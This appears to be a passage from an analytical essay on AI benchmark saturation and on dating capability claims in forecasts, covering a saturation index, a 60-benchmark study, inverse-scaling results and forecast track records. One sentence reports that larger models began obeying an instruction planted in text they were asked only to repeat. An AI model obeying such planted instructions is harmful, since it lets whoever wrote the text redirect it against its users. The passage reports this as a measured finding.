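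The index also depends on which models are included. The five IFBench scores come from two developers. Taking the best score in Ai2's post from each of xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the index from 0.83 to 0.07, even with the square root, because Anthropic's best model is 24 points behind xAI's. Adding MiniMax and Alibaba would push Anthropic out of the top five and bring the index back to about 0.77. The index can therefore be high even when a well-known model just below fifth place is far behind the leader.

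By November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed top IFBench scores of 83.3%, 82.9% and 82.9%. For these three, the index is above 0.98 whichever size one uses.

IFEval is one of the 60 benchmarks in the study, but Akhtar and colleagues plot its index without giving the value. It can be estimated roughly from the scores that different groups reported for GPT-5, o3, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.2, which run from 95.9% down to 94.8%. The estimate is 0.97 if the sample size is the square root of the number of prompts, and 0.48 if it is all 541 prompts.

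### The ceiling is missing from the index

A benchmark is defined as saturated when its top models' scores are both similar and near the ceiling. The index measures only how similar the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and any benchmark would meet the second condition.

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation rather than completion of the task. The index would be easier to interpret if it were called a stagnation index and reported with a separate estimate of the ceiling, based on questions that no model passes.

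### What sixty benchmarks show

For the main study, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and enough published results, and added others to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high. Judging by the calculations above, far fewer would probably reach these levels with the full number of questions.

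The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This simple trend was not statistically significant, and with 60 benchmarks in three age groups, a 12-point difference could easily arise by chance. If the high share among young benchmarks is typical, much of the loss of separation happens within two years.

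Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the index from many properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but it has many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, so the close fit doesn't show that it would predict the index well for new ones.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap produces a lower index. If the five IFBench scores came from 3,000 questions, the index would be 0.56 instead of 0.83, even with the same models and kind of question. This is a real advantage of large tests, but it would appear even if size had no influence on how fast models improve.

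The other comparisons look like this:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Templates | 14 with templated prompts, 46 without | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
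| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Flawed tests more saturated, but 21 months older on average |
| Who wrote the items | 24 by experts, 18 by crowd workers, 18 partly or fully automatic | Expert tests less saturated than others of similar age |

More popular benchmarks, as measured by citations, were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for the benchmarks' age.

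The paper's most surprising result is that keeping test data private seems to offer no protection against saturation, but the evidence is thin. The latest version counts only four private benchmarks, while the conference version counts eight. If four of eight private benchmarks were saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. With two of four, the range is about 7% to 93%. Even a strong protective effect could go unnoticed in samples this small.

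Keeping a test private prevents models from training on its items, but the test can still saturate as models get better at the task.

The results on format and templates rest on more benchmarks, but they don't rule out a difference. With a *p*-value of 0.10 and only 14 templated tests, a moderate effect of templates remains possible. The result on format does fit the history of exact constraints, since top scores on IFEval converged within about two years even though its responses are mostly free text.

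The study is also limited by measuring each benchmark only once. Its hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate faster, and testing them requires the date on which each one stopped separating models. A benchmark that saturated after six months and one that took five years look the same in a single snapshot. Akhtar and colleagues mention that many leaderboards are out of date, so the "top five" on an old test may be models that few people still use.

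### Do tests saturate in months?

According to one chapter of Stanford HAI's survey, evaluations meant to stay hard for years are now "saturated in months", but harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years". These claims are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different tests.

The survey's example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test that its designers made difficult for AI, on which the best models gained 30 points in a year. Despite this fast progress, the test had the lowest saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues' five examples, because its top models were still far apart. Scores can rise quickly at one time and converge at another, and a test is often most informative while they are rising.

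Some tests plausibly saturate within months. Jackson's estimate that most additions to Artificial Analysis' index saturate within about six months supports this, as does the high share of saturated benchmarks under two years old. IFEval remained useful for comparing frontier models for longer, close to two years.

### Mastery or a blunt test

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is good news when a test is valid and its top models score near the ceiling, because the models can do what the test measures. They distinguish this case from one in which the test is too coarse to show differences that still exist.

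The leading models have mastered IFEval's prompts, which each contain one to three mostly easy constraints. But even the best model in Vasileva's test usually broke at least one constraint when a prompt had seven, so a score of 95% on IFEval doesn't show that a model has mastered exact constraints in general.

Models' scores can also cluster because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often fail reject working solutions. Scores then level off below 100% for reasons unrelated to ability.

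In still other cases, models get similarly low scores because they share a weakness that a new method then removes. In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end after a technical breakthrough. The cluster of low scores on that test was not its ceiling.

Finally, the models may really be about equally good, in which case a better test would not separate them. In the Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, the best models of four companies were within 22 rating points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. On the usual scale for such ratings, the leader would win only about 53% of its comparisons with the fourth.

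Models with equal scores on common benchmarks can still differ in practice. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, describes the week in February 2026 when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out. Their headline scores were too close to settle which one to use, but people found differences in usability and in behavior over long tasks by working with them.

### Building tests that last longer

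The best-supported advice is to make tests larger. A test needs about 1,300 prompts for a gap between 80% and 83% to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and about 12,000 for a gap between 80% and 81%. Tests of exact constraints are easy to enlarge because software can generate the prompts and check the answers, although running the models still costs money. Larger tests help only if the leading models differ on some of the new prompts, since prompts that every model passes make the scores more precise without helping to distinguish the models.

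Harder items written by experts also seem to slow saturation, though the evidence is from a modest number of benchmarks. Benchmark designers can often make tests of exact constraints harder without writing new items, as Arize did by adding keywords to IFScale. Dai and Fan's counting test scores a model by the longest list it can count reliably, so the score has no maximum.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing tests with new items. This makes sense as a defense against contamination, but their results don't show that it prevents saturation. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, had the highest saturation index of the examples they print, and LiveCodeBench, which also grows over time, was in the "high" range. They name some projects as more resistant, including Dynabench, which collects questions that fool current models, and BIG-Bench, a very broad collection of tasks.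 Neither is among the 60 benchmarks in the study, so it did not measure how well those designs resist saturation.

Separate scores for different skills can reveal gaps that an average hides. For example, two models with the same total on IFBench might differ on counting and copying. However, splitting 300 prompts evenly into seven categories leaves about 43 in each, so a category score of 80% would have a standard error of about six points. Reporting scores by skill therefore also requires a larger test.

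Benchmark designers should also decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A sensible rule would specify which models to compare, say the best one from each of five model developers, and the smallest difference in score worth detecting. If the gaps between models stay smaller than that for two generations, the designers would first check whether any of the remaining failures were graded incorrectly. If the grading is correct and scores are well below the ceiling, they could keep the test and wait for models to improve. If scores are near the ceiling, they could make the test harder or replace it.

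A retired benchmark can still be useful for testing small models and for catching a new model version that does worse than its predecessor. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to preserve the record of progress. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two sets of scores, so the record can continue after the old benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models.

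Rules for retiring benchmarks matter most when people outside the field rely on the results. Akhtar and colleagues warn that governments may write fixed lists of benchmarks into their procedures and then be unable to update the lists as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because officials may wrongly conclude from it that a question about what models can do is settled.

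## Dating the capability claims that forecasts rely on

People who forecast AI progress can also treat an old test result as settled. One common argument starts from a simple failure:

1. A leading model fails at a simple exact task, such as copying a string.
2. A failure at something so simple shows a basic limit of the technology.
3. Advanced abilities, such as carrying out a research project, depend on overcoming that limit.
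4. Advanced abilities are therefore far off.

The first step in dating a capability claim is to observe a model attempting the task. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model would not copy 1,000 random letters correctly by luck. One exact copy therefore proves that the model can do it, though not that it can do it reliably. A failed copy proves only that the model failed with a particular prompt and settings.

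The second step needs more evidence than a failure. Guo and colleagues prove a basic limit for transformers that have no information about position, or whose only such information is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. Their theorem gives a condition under which every model in this class fails. Their results for transformers in general are more positive. They prove that for any sufficiently large maximum length, some two-layer transformer copies every string up to that length, however repetitive. They note that no fixed model can copy strings of unlimited length, but hardly any forecast depends on that.

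Even a real limit on what models can do doesn't show that a capability is far off, because the limit may not last long. The paper that introduced MATH, a test of contest math problems released in January 2021, reported that the best model solved about 7% of them. It said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as scale. That limit may have been real, but the best score reached 50% seventeen months after the release.

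### Repeating a sentence with its mistakes

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Such tasks would support the second step well, because building bigger models would make the problem worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 entries. One winner, Resisting Correction, tests whether a model can repeat a sentence without fixing the mistakes in it.

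A typical prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two sentences with correct copies, and then a sentence with a typo: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt then begins a copy of that sentence and ends just before the misspelled word. The scoring program marks the item as correct if the model gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors", so the model doesn't have to write anything. Guessing would score 50%.

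Small models usually favored the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more strongly biased toward likely sentences, which makes that bias harder to override with an instruction. The trend was steeper in two series of models further trained to be helpful assistants. However, Anthropic had trained one of these series on prompts formatted as dialogue, and the contest's different format may have affected the result.

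Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on Resisting Correction with the contest's prompt, with one solved example before it, and with a solved example that includes the reasoning.

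| Parameters | Contest prompt | One solved item added | Solved item with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.6% | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| 8 billion | 72.8% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| 62 billion | 76.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With the contest's prompt, accuracy falls sharply from the smallest model to the next and then recovers, a pattern Wei and colleagues call U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues correctly object that the largest PaLM model still does worse than the smallest. But the smallest model is an awkward reference point, because Google trained it on about a twentieth as much text as the other three. Its high score may be due more to how little English it had learned than to its size.

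The second column matters more for the argument because it shows that adding one solved item to the prompt cut the largest model's error rate from 17.3% to 1.6%, without any change to the model. Most of its failures therefore came from the prompt. A forecaster who treated those failures as a limit on the model's ability to copy text would have underestimated a model that already existed.

In the last column, the smallest model scored 95.2% when the program compared two probabilities, but only 0.8% when the model had to write out its reasoning and its answer, which the program then checked for an exact match. Wei and colleagues attributed such low scores to the model's limited ability to reason in writing. Someone who saw only the 0.8% might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't repeat a sentence.

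On six of the 11 winning tasks, PaLM's performance was U-shaped, falling and then rising with model size. It kept falling on four tasks and improved throughout on one. With a solved example in the prompt, performance on those four became either U-shaped or flat. Improvement with size can also reverse. Another of the contest's tasks asks a model to repeat or capitalize text that contains an instruction, such as a request to list the Seven Dwarves, without obeying it. Larger models did better up to a point, then got worse as they began to follow the planted instruction.

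*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeated the Resisting Correction task with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three became more accurate as they reasoned longer. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning rather than model size, so it doesn't directly test the original trend, but it shows another way to reduce the errors. On a related task, where the model must end a famous saying with the wrong word, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

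A year later, Wen and colleagues found that leading models failed at a different text-repeating task, which used long strings full of repetition. "Repeating text" is therefore too broad a label for a forecast. Progress on text with typos did not carry over to these strings, and failure on them doesn't mean that models still correct typos when asked to repeat text.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

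Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed earlier forecasts for the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 and found that most experts had expected too little from language models. In a 2021 contest, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted the best scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. They thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

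Experts also misjudged tasks that have no numerical score. In a mid-2022 survey, they expected AI to be years away from writing an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

Steinhardt's next forecasts, for July 2023, were much better. The results on both benchmarks fell near the middle of his range. In a later survey, which Epoch AI reviewed, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The median forecasts were fairly accurate on most benchmarks. The table combines the two contests.

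| Benchmark | Forecast for | Score when forecasters began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | June 2022 | About 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | End of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
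| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | End of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the six benchmarks on which models fell clearly short of the forecasts. Some forecasters had argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb, so they forecast scores near 90%, where they expected the ceiling to be. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down to about 80%, because 87% of the problems have each been solved by at least one model. On Cybench, the forecasters who explained their low estimates often cited the tasks' difficulty and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores.

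Some of the survey's starting scores were out of date almost immediately. Around the time it opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The organizers updated the figures several weeks later, but some people had already reasoned from the old ones, and outdated scores can mislead even well-informed forecasters.

The people in this survey aren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, yet they still underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. But public predictions of sweeping change have a poor record. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a collection of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. Taylor points out that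 people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make predictions about it, which skews the sample.

In the same collection, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

One forecast on Taylor's list turned on an exact constraint, and it was her own. In 2023 she considered a prompt that asks for a sequence of 20 words containing exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. This sequence is a solution:

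> red red blue blue green green green pink pink pink one two three four five six seven eight nine ten

Taylor thought models might solve this exact prompt by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the forecast as false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

Another judge might have marked the forecast as true. Counting a long row of identical letters also involves repetition, and models still had trouble with it in 2026. Whether that task is "similar" and "easy" is a matter of opinion, so the forecast had no definite answer. The prompt is also ambiguous, because "green green green" contains "green green". A checker that counted those pairs separately would reject every possible sequence.

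### The facts that date a claim

Papers that evaluate language models often omit details a forecaster would need. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 such papers. Among those they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

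The paper gives an invented example of how this could go wrong. A study tests GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The conclusion in its abstract is that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each step is understandable, but the headline covers models that the study didn't test.

The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available ones. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This median relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimates may have inflated the gap, or researchers who report dates may also use newer models.

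Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests. For exact constraints, eight facts cover most of what a forecaster needs to know. The table lists these eight facts for the claim "frontier models cannot copy text", using the test by Wen and colleagues.

| Fact | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Model versions | Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview), GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6 Plus |
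| Test date | June 11–14, 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | Low for Gemini; off for DeepSeek and Qwen; not specified for GPT-5.5 and Claude |
| Tools | None |
| Inputs | Strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, with only two different symbols, and lists of 200 to 500 numbers; all chosen to contain repetition |
| Attempts | One scored answer per input, with 50 inputs for each length range |
| Score | Exact match after minor clean-up; accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50% |
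| Best known result | A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2D-RoPE copied similar strings with 100% accuracy at 2,000 tokens and 92% at 4,000 |

A dated version of the claim would read, "In June 2026, five leading models often made mistakes when copying long, repetitive strings in one attempt, without tools and, where the setting is known, with little or no reasoning." Unlike the original, this version doesn't suggest a limit on language models in general. The last row of the table rules out such a limit, since a far smaller language model did well on the same kind of string.

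Reasoning effort belongs on the list because it can raise or lower a score. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* gave models easy counting questions with irrelevant Python code mixed in. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate as they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's reasoning models became more accurate when the prompt set the amount of reasoning.

Output limits can restrict a model's reasoning even when reasoning is turned on. For the strings of "a" and "b", Wen and colleagues capped each answer at 128 tokens plus four per symbol. If reasoning counted towards the cap, the model had little room to number the symbols or check a draft before answering.

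The number of attempts matters because software can easily check a copy against its source. Suppose a model copies a string correctly 40% of the time. With five independent attempts, it would produce at least one correct copy 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), and the software could keep a correct one. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake every time, which is likely at a temperature of 0. Wen and colleagues used that setting for most of the models, so their single attempts don't show how much retries would help.

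Small losses from several test settings can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the model keeps 63% of its performance. They warn that real settings interact and can offset each other, so the figure is illustrative, not an estimate for any particular test.

### What newer models change

The dated claim about June 2026 stays true whatever later models can do, but the original may become false because "frontier models" refers to different models every time a developer releases a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 since the test, so the test no longer covers their best models.

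New releases can improve a lot, but they can also get worse at simple tasks, so it isn't safe to assume either that newer models have solved the problem or that nothing has changed. GPT-5.5 could count only about half as many identical items as GPT-5.4, while Alibaba's score on IFBench rose by 24 points in one generation. A tenfold drop in errors per token could turn a model that fails nearly every 4,000-token copy into one that gets most of them right.

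Running the test again would be better than guessing. Wen and colleagues have published their code, and their main test needs only 700 answers per model. The effect on the claim would depend on the result:

- If a newer model copies nearly every string with the same settings, "frontier models cannot copy text" is false. If the developer had to change how the model encodes position, the old design did have a real weakness, but one that lasted less than a year after the test.
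- If the model fails without reasoning and succeeds with it, the claim holds only for immediate answers. That would still matter to anyone who runs models with reasoning off to save money.
- If it fails even with high reasoning effort, the claim becomes stronger than it was in June, because it then covers another generation and a more favorable setting.

A date is not enough without the models being compared, as the opposite statements about IFBench's saturation in May and June 2026 show.

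Someone forecasting progress on copying could ask whether, before July 2027, any publicly available model will copy at least 48 of 50 new nested strings of 2,048 to 4,095 symbols, in one attempt each and without tools. This question has a definite answer, but the answer would be informative about general progress only if the developer had not trained the model on strings of this kind. Outsiders usually can't verify that, so a "yes" would be firm evidence that models can learn the task and weaker evidence that they had become more careful in general.

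### Simple failures alongside major proofs

Some simple failures have lasted through several generations of models, so people who cite them have a better case than the history of Resisting Correction suggests. Dai and Fan tested models from many developers and found that the typical limit on counting identical items only about doubled from 2024 to 2026, and that reasoning made little difference. A badly chosen prompt is a poor explanation for a pattern this consistent. Current models seem to have a real and lasting difficulty with items that look alike, which gives the second step of the argument some support in this case.

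The third step is much weaker, because AI solved major open problems in mathematics while these failures persisted. Evidently a model can find a proof without being able to count several hundred identical letters. People generally learn to count long before they learn to prove theorems, and a forecaster who expected the same of models would have concluded that such proofs were many years away.

Wen and colleagues make the opposite inference. They ask why models that perform at gold-medal level in mathematics and programming olympiads shouldn't be expected to copy text perfectly. The question would be fair about a person, but models' success at hard tasks turned out to be a poor guide to how well they copy text. Both inferences assume that tasks are difficult for models in the same order as they are for people.

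The two kinds of task also differ in how often a model has to succeed. A system looking for a proof can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, as long as a person or program can recognize a correct proof. Someone who asks a chatbot to copy a serial number usually gets one answer and uses it. A model can therefore be good enough to make discoveries but too unreliable for routine work that nobody checks.

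Simple failures are weak evidence about whether AI will soon prove a particular theorem. They are more relevant to whether it can take over office work without supervision, because small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent retypes 200 account numbers a day and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets through only 37% of its days without a mistake.

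A weakness at one step prevents a model from doing a job only if nobody finds a way around it. For example, an agent that makes mistakes when retyping account numbers could run a script that reads them from a file. A forecast that treats copying or counting as an obstacle should name the job that depends on it and explain why ordinary software couldn't do that part. Commercial use has grown quickly despite the known weaknesses. Epoch AI reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion.
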